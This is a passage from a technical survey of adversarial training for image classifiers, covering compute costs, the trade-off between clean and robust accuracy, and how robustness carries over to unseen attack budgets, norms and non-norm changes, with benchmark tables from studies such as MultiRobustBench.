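Every variant described so far needs more computation than ordinary training, and most also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. The extra computation is easier to work out than the loss of accuracy.

### Counting the compute

If one forward and backward pass over the whole training set counts as one unit of compute, ordinary training for 200 epochs takes 200 units. Over the same number of epochs, single-step adversarial training adds 200 units for its attacks, and ten-step PGD adds 2,000. Ensemble adversarial training with three frozen networks attacks the current model on one batch in four, which adds 50 units. The frozen networks' single-step gradients add another three units if the developer computes them once and stores them.

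| Method | Attack passes per epoch | Total units | Total if an attack pass costs two thirds of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Single-step training | 1 | 400 | 333 |
| PGD training, ten steps | 10 | 2,200 | 1,533 |
| Ensemble training, three frozen networks | 0.25 | 250, plus 3 once | 233, plus 2 once |

The last column corrects the largest simplification by accounting for the fact that an attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a backward pass for the pixels alone takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and that a full backward pass takes twice as much. An attack step is therefore equivalent to two forward passes, and an ordinary training step to three. A step of their own training loop, which uses ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss, is equivalent to 27 forward passes: 20 for the attack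 steps, one for the clean prediction that the attack needs for comparison, and six for the loss, which runs on both the clean and the attacked image. This is nine times the compute of ordinary training, or 1,800 units for 200 epochs.

The count also assumes that the frozen networks are as large as the model in training and that all methods need the same number of epochs. For ensemble training, it includes attacks on whole batches, although the method replaces only half of each batch. Attacking only that half would lower the total to 225 units. Measured times can differ from these figures. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, PGD training took 3.7 times as long as FGSM training with a random start, while the table implies a ratio of 5.5 or 4.6. Work common to both methods, such as loading data, and the number of attack steps may each explain part of the difference.

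Ensemble training takes this little compute only if the developer can reuse stored gradients. Random cropping makes that difficult because a stored gradient applies to only one exact image. The usual crops give each CIFAR-10 image 81 possible windows, and flips double that to 162 versions. Storing gradients for all of them would take 486 units of compute for three frozen networks, more than twice as much as ordinary training. Computing the gradients afresh for each cropped batch would raise the total to 400 units, the same as single-step training.

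Cropping and flipping the stored perturbation together with its image takes less compute. The two stay aligned, but the frozen network might have given a different gradient for the cropped picture, and the padded border has no perturbation. Storage space isn't a problem, because FGSM needs only the sign of each gradient entry, which takes about 19 megabytes per frozen network for all of CIFAR-10. PubDef, which stores multi-step examples, would take about 620 units for 200 epochs, going by the approximate timings given earlier.

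### What larger runs add

Training compute grows in proportion to both the number of weights and the number of images processed. A network with 267 million weights trained for 2,000 epochs takes about 74 times as much compute as one with 36 million weights trained for 200 epochs. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues processed 500 million images during training, as many as in 10,000 epochs of CIFAR-10. At nine times the ordinary compute per image, that equals 90,000 epochs of ordinary training, and each epoch takes more compute because the network is so large.

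Generating images takes extra compute. A diffusion model runs its network at least once per denoising step, so an image made in 20 steps takes at least 20 forward passes. Training on that image once takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes through the classifier. If the two networks are of similar size, generating an image therefore takes about as much compute as training on it once. The best model used 300 million different generated images, and its training total of just over 10²¹ operations doesn't include the compute used to generate them. However, a developer who trains several models can reuse the same images and only has to generate them once.

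A larger network also needs more compute for every prediction. For a model with many users, this can matter more than the compute used in training.

### Why the most accurate classifier may not be robust

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a constructed classification problem in which it is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many other features are only weakly related to the label. Each is a small number η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

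Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, a third of η, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on this average.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This changes the average signal from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label, and the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

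No other way of combining the features avoids the conflict. If the weak features look like those of a −1 input, the input could be a natural −1 input or an attacked +1 input. The weak features have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so only the reliable feature can help to tell them apart.

| Reliable feature | Share of natural −1 inputs | Share of attacked +1 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5% | 95% |
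| −1 | 95% | 5% |

If the classifier answers +1 whenever the reliable feature is +1, it gets 95% of the attacked inputs right and 5% of the natural ones wrong. If it does so only some of the time, both percentages shrink in proportion, so each point of clean error comes with 19 points of robust accuracy. Answering +1 when the reliable feature is −1 gains much less robust accuracy per point of clean error. The same reasoning applies with the signs reversed. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19 times the clean error rate, or p/(1 − p) times if the reliable feature is right with probability p.

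A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data wouldn't change these limits, because they come from the problem itself.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels that were weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. When they trained deep networks on few images, adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, most clearly on MNIST, but with more images it gave lower clean accuracy.

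### The argument that a classifier can have both

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real images don't behave like this artificial problem. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1.

| Data set | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual budget ε |
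|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with broader classes, exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the usual perturbation budget.

This makes it simple to prove that a perfect robust classifier exists. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on the change. The proof doesn't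 apply to the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap.

The proof is weaker than it looks because it requires a classifier with access to every possible member of each class. A developer has only the training images, and a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any of the cats. The distances within a data set may also overstate how far apart the classes are. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, a change of 8/255 sometimes made people see a different animal.

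Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on poor generalization. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly, and about 93% of them under ten-step PGD. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness appeared mainly on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

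Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped in some of these experiments. It raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% with TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. When added to plain PGD training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy slightly. The networks' high training accuracy suggests they had overfitted, so early stopping might have given some of the same benefit.

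The results with generated images are stronger evidence for this explanation. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues is 6.5 points more accurate on clean images than the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, and almost 30 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Some of this improvement came from using a larger network, but both accuracies could not have risen so much if the trade-off between them were fixed.

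Tsipras and colleagues saw the loss of clean accuracy appear as they added data, but they used no more data than the original data sets contained. Both results make sense if an ordinary model learns most of what it can from 50,000 images while a robust model needs many more. But an ordinary CIFAR-10 model can reach over 96% clean accuracy, so some of the loss remains and may be unavoidable.

### The variants side by side

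The table shows one representative of each variant.

| Variant | Network | Training data | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with averaged weights | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 82.36 | 50.49 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| Single-step training (LIET) | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 80.68 | 49.99 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
| PGD training with generated images | WRN-94-16 | CIFAR-10 and 300 million generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
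| Ensemble training, two frozen networks | Inception ResNet v2 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 73.0 | Worst of 20 transfer attacks, 16/256 |
| PubDef | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 78.6 | 63.0 | Worst of 264 transfer attacks |

PGD training and LIET are the only methods in the table that can be ranked against each other, because only they share the same network, data and attack. The model trained on generated images also had a much larger network. The figures for ensemble training and PubDef are for attackers without the weights, and would be far lower under a white-box attack. Those two results aren't comparable with each other either, because transfer attacks improved greatly between the two tests.

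Comparing each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design gives a fairer measure of the clean accuracy lost. Ensemble training reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points. PubDef reduced it by 1.8 points in the ImageNet tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, and PGD training reduced it by 10.3 points in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues. The ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 experiments had 93.81% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

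A developer can use these differences to estimate how common attacks must be before robust training reduces the total harm from errors. If all errors are equally harmful, the PGD-trained network does less harm only when more than about 19% of inputs are attacks (10.3 / (10.3 + 43.5)). For PubDef, the threshold is about 3%, counting only transfer attacks. Both thresholds are lower if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones, which is likely when an attacker chooses the inputs.

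### Changing the weight in TRADES

The simplest way to recover clean accuracy is to lower β, the weight that TRADES gives to stability under attack. This adds no compute at prediction time, but the developer has to train a new model for each value of β. Earlier results on a ResNet-18 showed a steady trade-off, with clean accuracy falling by more than five points as β rose from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues found a less regular pattern under ten-step PGD.

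| β | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | Restricted ImageNet clean (%) | Restricted ImageNet robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 92.27 | 79.90 |
| 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 90.75 | 82.28 |
| 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 88.92 | 82.13 |

On CIFAR-10, β = 3 gave better clean accuracy and robustness than β = 1. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robustness. It is therefore worth testing a few values on the developer's own data instead of copying one from a paper.

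### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

Another approach is to run an ordinary network and a robust one on each input and mix their class probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS are two methods of this kind. Adaptive smoothing uses an additional network to choose α for each input. MixedNUTS instead transforms the networks' scores before mixing them and doesn't train either network further.

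Mixing works best when the robust network is confident in its correct answers and unsure when it is wrong. Suppose the robust network's weight, α, is 0.6. On a clean image of a cat, the robust network gives "dog" a probability of 0.45 and "cat" 0.35, but the ordinary network gives "cat" 0.99. The mixture gives "cat" about 0.61, which corrects the mistake. Under attack, the ordinary network may give nearly all its probability to a wrong class, which adds up to 0.4 to that class in the mixture. To guarantee a correct answer, the robust network must then give the correct class a lead of at least 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, over every other class. With a smaller lead, the mixture may misclassify an image that the robust network alone would have classified correctly.

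A higher α lowers the lead needed, to 0.25 at α = 0.8, but gives the ordinary network less power to correct mistakes on clean images. Each prediction requires running both networks, so two networks of equal size double the compute. An ordinary network that uses a quarter of the robust one's compute adds 25%. The evaluator also has to attack the whole mixture, including any part that chooses α. The tests should include transfer attacks, because Djilani and colleagues found a mixed model relatively weak against them.

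### Training separate learners and merging them

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid the extra cost per prediction by merging the weights of two networks during training. Their method for balancing clean and robust accuracy works as follows:

1. Train one copy of the network on clean images and another on PGD examples, each with its own training settings.
2. After every update, move a third set of weights slightly towards a weighted average of the two copies.
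3. After the first 75 of 120 epochs, reset both copies to the third set of weights every few epochs.
4. Deploy the third set.

The resets stop the two copies from drifting too far apart. In tests of a version with three copies, resetting them every epoch gave each too little time to specialize, and resetting every five epochs worked best. The table compares the two-copy version with plain PGD training and TRADES at β = 1. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, in percent.

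| Data and network | PGD training | TRADES, β = 1 | Merged learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.88 / 40.32 | 89.09 / 46.07 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 87.20 / 49.81 | 91.03 / 52.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 / 23.87 | 60.18 / 23.22 | 62.97 / 23.96 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02 / 34.96 | – | 65.48 / 35.88 |

The merged model is better on both measures in every row, and it is the same size as the others, so its predictions take no more compute. Training the extra copy on clean images raises the compute for an epoch from 11 units to 12, by the count at the start of this section. Training also needs memory for three sets of weights.

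However, some of the gain may come from averaging weights over time, which is built into the third set. The PGD result on the ResNet-18 is close to the one Pan and Yao measured without averaging. Compared with their averaged PGD model, the merged one has 6.7 points more clean accuracy and 4.4 points less robust accuracy. This comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different training settings, but it suggests that merging may mostly trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy. Developers could check this by comparing the method with PGD training that also uses averaged weights. The method's theoretical error bound doesn't settle the question, because it assumes convex losses, which deep networks don't have.

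The three-copy version adds a learner trained on ℓ2 attacks. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it had 88.03% clean accuracy, 43.23% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack and 63.40% under ℓ2 AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues also report a "Union" accuracy of 53.32%, but they define it as the average of the two robust accuracies. The true union accuracy can't be higher than 43.23%.

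## How far robustness carries over to unseen attacks

An unseen attack can differ from the training attack in four ways. It may use another algorithm within the same norm and budget, a larger budget, another norm, or a change that no norm describes well, such as blur, a colour shift, rotation or snow. A model can withstand one of these and fail completely on another, so anyone claiming robustness to "unseen attacks" needs to specify which kind.

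### Another algorithm, same norm and budget

PGD-trained networks lose the least accuracy when only the attack algorithm changes. In the results described earlier, replacing 20-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered their accuracy by about two to six points. Single-step training is less dependable because of catastrophic overfitting. PubDef's robustness carries over well to transfer attacks from sources it didn't train on, but not to white-box attacks.

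Hou and Liu (2026) found a larger loss for PGD training in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. Their ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, had an accuracy of 43.10% under 20-step PGD and 31.29% under AutoAttack, and their WideResNet had 45.09% and 37.51%. Pan and Yao measured 44.33% under AutoAttack for plain PGD training on a ResNet-18, so something in the newer training recipe probably made these networks less robust than they could have been. Robust overfitting is a likely cause, because Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs and don't mention early stopping. Their results are still useful for comparing budgets, because all their PGD models used the same recipe.

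### Larger and smaller budgets

Hou and Liu trained one network at each of five budgets and tested every network at all five. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, except in the first results column, which gives clean accuracy.

| Trained at | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09 | 27.78 | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
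| 1/255 | 93.09 | 83.65 | 71.31 | 41.12 | 7.12 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 82.85 | 75.03 | 51.65 | 17.95 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 80.64 | 74.22 | 56.07 | 26.78 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 74.32 | 68.10 | 56.97 | 31.29 |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalizes poorly to others. The table supports this for large differences in budget but not for small ones. When the attacker's budget is twice the training budget, the network is only about four points less accurate than one trained at the attacker's budget. At four times the training budget, the difference is 13 to 15 points, and at eight times it is 24. The WideResNet shows the same pattern with somewhat larger differences. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where Hou and Liu used 20-step PGD, a ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 was three to four points less accurate against attacks at 8/255 than one trained at 8/255.

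The differences may not stay this small beyond 8/255, the largest budget in the study. At 16/255, the pixel-reweighting model described earlier had 10.70% accuracy, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 30.65% by training with PGD at that budget. The experiments used different settings, but a gap of about 20 points suggests that underestimating the attacker does more harm at larger budgets.

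Training at too large a budget mostly hurts accuracy on clean and slightly altered images. The network trained at 8/255 does slightly better at 4/255 than the one trained at 4/255, but it is 7 points behind the matched network at 2/255 and 9 points behind at 1/255. Its clean accuracy is 11 points lower than the ordinary network's. A developer unsure between two neighbouring budgets therefore loses little accuracy under attack by choosing the larger one, but should check how much accuracy drops on clean images.

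Training can also draw a random budget for each example. When the budget was drawn uniformly from the five budgets, clean accuracy was 87.59%, 3.5 points higher than with a fixed budget of 8/255, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 39.21%, 3.9 points lower. These results are close to those of the network trained at 4/255, which has slightly higher clean accuracy and is slightly less robust at 8/255.

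Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features, which adds 4.6% more weights. It reached 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% under PGD at 8/255, both better than the network trained at 8/255. They claim that the new network matches or beats the best PGD-trained one at every budget under all three attacks tested, but their AutoAttack results contradict this. At 8/255, the new method had 25.28% accuracy on the ResNet-18 and 24.47% on the WideResNet, compared with 31.29% and 37.51% for PGD training. Its accuracy fell by 20 points or more from PGD to AutoAttack, which is a reason to test for gradient masking. To get its best results at each budget, the network must also be given the attack's strength, which a developer rarely knows.

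### Another norm

Training under ℓ∞ covers only part of what an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker can do. On a 32-by-32 colour image with 3,072 values, each scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move by 0.031. A change that uses the full budget everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, well beyond the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an ℓ2 attacker can spend that 0.5 on a single value, moving it 16 times as far as the ℓ∞ limit allows, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. An ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, is more extreme still, enough to move seven values all the way from 0 to 1.

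The linear classifier from the start shows why ℓ∞ training can protect least against ℓ1 attacks. When this training changed the classifier's weights to (2, 0, 0), the damage from an ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.2 fell by 0.3, but the damage from an ℓ2 attack fell by only 0.06. The damage from an ℓ1 attack stayed the same because it depends only on the largest weight, which hadn't changed.

Talluri found the same order of difficulty when testing ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ℓ∞ leaderboard, including models trained with generated images and one trained with a single-step method. The ℓ1 attack was the most damaging for every model whose results the paper shows by norm. Across the ten models, accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞, and accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower.

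There are several reasons not to rely on the 23.5-point figure:

- The audit used five ℓ∞ budgets, five ℓ2 budgets and four ℓ1 budgets, but the paper doesn't specify which of them produced the drop. A larger ℓ1 budget alone would make it bigger.
- EAD, an older attack, was the only ℓ1 attack. A stronger one would probably find more adversarial examples.
- The paper's abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but its results section gives 11.2 points for that gap.
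- The same 23.5 points appear both as the average over ten models and as the drop for a single model.
- One listed accuracy, 64.58%, belongs to a network with 28 layers in the audit but to one with 106 layers in the leaderboard paper by Croce and colleagues.

The audit is therefore weak evidence that ℓ∞-trained models are vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks, and it gives no usable estimate of how much accuracy they lose. It also doesn't isolate the effect of generated images, because the models' training differs in many other ways.

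### Changes that no norm describes

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argue that real attackers will adapt their methods and won't limit themselves to changes that are small in some norm. They built ImageNet-UA, which tests ImageNet models on attacks not used in training, and designed four new attacks for it. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is a narrow measure of a model's robustness.

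Their attacks include optimized versions of natural effects. In a snow or fog attack, the attacker searches for the pattern that harms the model's accuracy most, which is harder to withstand than random weather. An elastic attack shifts pixels by small, smoothly varying amounts, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched. A JPEG attack changes the compressed form of the image instead of its pixels.

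Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each model with a specialist, a model trained on the attack being tested. They add up the model's accuracies over several attack strengths and divide by the specialist's total. For example, if a model has accuracies of 60%, 30% and 10% at three strengths of an elastic attack, and the specialist has 70%, 55% and 35%, the model's score is 100/160, or 62.5 out of 100.

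### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, applied a similar idea to 16 CIFAR-10 models, nine types of attack and 20 strengths of each, or 180 attacks in total. The nine types are:

- ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks
- two JPEG attacks, with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits on the change to the compressed image
- elastic attacks and StAdv, which both move pixels to slightly different positions
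- ReColor, which applies a gradual change to the colours
- attacks with a limit on LPIPS, a distance that compares how another trained network represents the two images internally

The models had not trained on most of the attack strengths. For example, an ℓ2 model trained at a budget of 0.5 had encountered only 2.76% of the test conditions, counting unaltered images as one condition. The ℓ∞ attacks went up to a budget of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. No model had trained on all nine attack types.

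The benchmark's two metrics are based on the competitiveness ratio, which is the model's accuracy under an attack divided by that of a specialist ResNet-18. Dai and colleagues report the average and the lowest of these ratios, multiplied by 100. In the elastic example above, the three scaled ratios are 86, 55 and 29, so the average score is 56 and the worst-case score is 29. A score can exceed 100 if the model beats the specialist, for instance because it uses a larger network.

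The other metric, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy drops between a trained attack and another attack of similar difficulty, where difficulty is the specialist's error on that attack. Suppose the specialists have 45% and 47% error on two attacks, and the model has 52% accuracy on the one it trained on and 20% on the other. Its accuracy differs by 32 points and the difficulty by 2, so the ratio is 16. The stability constant is the largest such ratio among pairs whose difficulty differs by at most three points, so a lower value is better. Because one pair with almost equal difficulty can produce a very large value, the constant is more useful for ranking similar models than on its own.

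The table gives the three best models on each leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Three norms, with extra real images | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | ℓ2, with a million generated images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | Three norms, no extra images | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | LPIPS attacks, with variation regularization | 72.47 | 3.30 |
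| Worst case, 2nd | LPIPS attacks | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Random changes only, with manifold regularization | 72.14 | 2.47 |

Variation regularization penalizes differences between the model's outputs on altered versions of the same image. Manifold regularization encourages similar internal activity on randomly altered images and doesn't use adversarial examples.

The average scores are fairly good, but the worst-case scores are close to zero. A score of 3.30 means that at least one of the 180 attacks reduces the model to 3.3% of the specialist's accuracy, so its absolute accuracy is below 3.3%. Every model in the benchmark therefore did worse under its worst attack than random guessing among ten classes, which gives 10% accuracy. Union accuracy would be at least as low.

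A worst-case score is hard to use for choosing between these models. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time under any attack, so it would score at least 10 and top the worst-case leaderboard. Dai and colleagues observed a related effect during ℓ∞ training, where the worst-case score started relatively high, when the untrained network was effectively guessing, and fell sharply in the first 50 epochs as the network learned to classify images. A difference between 2.47 and 3.30 is weak evidence of which model is safer. The finding that all 16 models fail badly on at least one attack is much more informative.

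The elastic and StAdv attacks, which move pixels around, were generally the hardest to resist. The best average score on elastic attacks was 38.48, from an ℓ∞ model trained with generated images. The best on StAdv was 50.35, from a model trained on LPIPS attacks. Rotating the whole image or changing its overall hue, contrast or brightness did much less damage. A model that withstands these changes may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that moves each pixel separately.

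The choice of training norm also affected broad robustness. Two of the models came from Rebuffi and colleagues and used the same architecture and a million generated images. The version trained with ℓ2 ranked second on average, while the version trained with ℓ∞, the norm most leaderboards use, ranked seventh.

In 2026, Talluri still ranked worst-case robustness to several kinds of attack as the most important open problem in the area. That ranking is based on the 2023 results, not a new run of the benchmark, so it doesn't show whether more recent models do better. The audit of ten models covers only the three norms and leaves out the attacks that move pixels.

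### Training on one unusual change

Developers can train a model on image changes that no norm describes, but it may become robust only to the versions it was trained on. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on images, half of which had semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over them. The first network was trained on a single pattern in one colour scheme, the second on that pattern in two colour schemes, and the third on random patterns in both. The robustness carried over to patterns with a different structure but not to new colours.

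Six human participants, choosing among ten classes, classified more than 93% of the masked images correctly even at the highest opacity tested. The fine-tuned network improved substantially on this task, while the accuracy of the other networks often dropped sharply at the lowest opacity. A developer who trains on a particular pattern should therefore vary its colours as well as its shape, and hold out some colours for the final test.

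### What predicts robustness to untrained changes

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines choices that a developer makes before and during training. It fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks with every combination of two losses, three protocols and six data sets, which gives 1,440 models. All of them were trained on ten-step ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, then tested on clean images, AutoAttack in three norms (ℓ∞ at 4/255, ℓ2 at 2 and ℓ1 at 75), and 11 common corruptions, including blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression.

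The study is aimed at developers with little training data of their own, for example in medical imaging. Its main findings are:

- TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training, with a clear advantage on large networks.
- Convolutional networks did better than attention-based ones, although attention-based ones are increasingly popular. Hybrids of the two were promising.
- With enough compute, networks pretrained with ordinary labels on large data sets did best. Pretraining on images and text together was also promising.
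- When compute was limited, networks that had already had adversarial pretraining did best, but this advantage grew little with network size.
- Updating all the weights worked better overall than training only the final layer.
- Adversarially pretrained networks could gain from fine-tuning with a different loss. All five had used plain adversarial training, so here this means switching to TRADES.

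The study varied one choice at a time over many combinations and tuned the training settings, so its findings are more dependable than comparisons between leaderboard entries. But its five test conditions include clean images and the ℓ∞ attack used in training. A choice can improve the overall result by raising accuracy on those two alone, so the rankings don't directly measure how well robustness transfers. The networks had 5 million to 90 million weights, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

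The evidence on network size is mixed. Dai and colleagues trained ResNets with 18 to 101 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the two smallest generally had the best average scores over all attacks. This held for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and LPIPS training, even though larger networks are usually more robust to the attack they train on. They suggest that larger networks overfit to the type of attack used in training. However, the larger LPIPS-trained networks tended to do better under the StAdv and ReColor attacks.

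Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 pretrained image models on colour changes, patterns, added objects, corruptions and artistic versions, and found that larger models were clearly more robust. A tenfold increase in network size lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 points, while the same increase in training data lowered it by only about 3. Larger networks had also tended to train on more data, so the data figure may include some of the effect of size. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. None of these models had PGD training, so the result shows that scale helps against unusual changes in general, but not that it makes adversarial training transfer better.

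Longer training can also affect robustness to trained and untrained attacks differently. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, LPIPS-trained networks became less robust to LPIPS attacks after about 100 epochs, as robust overfitting would predict. Their robustness to most other attacks, though not to elastic attacks, kept improving until training ended at 200 epochs. A developer who stops early based on robustness to the training attack may therefore give up some robustness to other attacks, so it helps to save the weights from several epochs and compare them on a held-out type of attack.

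### Do generated data, augmentation or ensemble examples improve transfer?

A training method that raises accuracy under the attack used in training usually helps against other attacks too. To show that the method improves transfer, a developer has to show that it helps against those other attacks more than its gain on the training attack would predict. Suppose that, across many models, each extra point of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks comes with half a point under elastic attacks. A method that adds ten points under ℓ∞ attacks and five under elastic attacks has then improved robustness but not transfer. If it adds eight points under elastic attacks instead, the ℓ∞ gain doesn't account for three of them.

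OODRobustBench, a benchmark that Li, Wang and co-authors published in 2023, tests 706 robust models on changes in the type of image and on attacks they hadn't trained on. The models were usually considerably less robust under these conditions than in the standard test, but their robustness in the standard test strongly predicted their robustness under the new ones, and the relationship was roughly linear. A gain on unseen attacks is therefore weak evidence of better transfer if the model also improved on the trained attack.

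The evidence on generated data is the best controlled of the three variants. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with and without a million generated CIFAR-10 images, running each setup three times. They repeated the comparison for four kinds of training attack. The table shows the effect of the generated images.

| Attack used in training | Average score | Worst-case score | Stability |
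|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Better | About the same | About the same |
| ℓ∞ | Better | About the same | Better |
| ℓ2 | Better | Worse | Better |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Better | Better | About the same |

The average score improved in every case. Stability also improved under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, which hints at better transfer because performance drops less between the attacks used in training and others of similar difficulty. But the stability constant depends on the worst pair of attacks, and it didn't improve under the other two kinds of training. Dai and colleagues also didn't check whether the average scores rose more than better robustness to the training attack would predict.

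For the networks trained against LPIPS attacks, generated images improved the worst-case scores for LPIPS, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and both JPEG attacks. They didn't help against elastic attacks, and they made the networks clearly less robust to StAdv's spatial changes and ReColor's colour changes, so generated data doesn't improve transfer in general. One possible reason is that it helps the network learn the training attack's particular limits more precisely, but the experiment doesn't test this.

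Extra real images give a similar result. The first and third models on the average leaderboard used the same training method and architecture, but only the first had extra real images. Its clean accuracy was 7.4 points higher and its average score was 4.2 points higher. But its stability constant was also higher, at 1901 compared with 1494, which means a sharper drop on some attack it wasn't trained on.

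None of these studies includes a controlled comparison of image augmentation. The models from Rebuffi and colleagues on MultiRobustBench also differ from the plain PGD and TRADES entries in network size and in their use of generated images, so their scores don't isolate the effect of augmentation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used standard augmentation with both losses and didn't compare it with training without augmentation. A developer who tests augmentation on corruptions should also check whether the augmentations overlap with the test corruptions. A model trained on blurred or recoloured images may do well on blur or colour tests because it has already seen very similar images.

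There is even less evidence on how ensemble adversarial training performs outside its own threat model. None of the 16 models on MultiRobustBench was trained on examples from other, fixed models. The PubDef tests used many unseen source models and attack algorithms but didn't vary the norm or budget. Hou and Liu tested an ensemble with five times as many weights as a single network, but this was a group of networks used together, not a model trained with ensemble adversarial training. It had 94.46% clean accuracy and only 20.13% under PGD at 8/255, less than half the accuracy of the single network trained at that budget.

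Developers can run the missing comparison themselves. They can first train several ordinary PGD models with the same network at slightly different budgets, then plot each model's accuracy under the training attack against its accuracy under a held-out attack. The resulting line shows what held-out accuracy to expect at each level of accuracy under the training attack. They can then add augmentation or other models' examples, keep everything else the same, and check whether the new model lies clearly above the line. Each setting needs at least three random seeds.

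## Training against several kinds of attack at once

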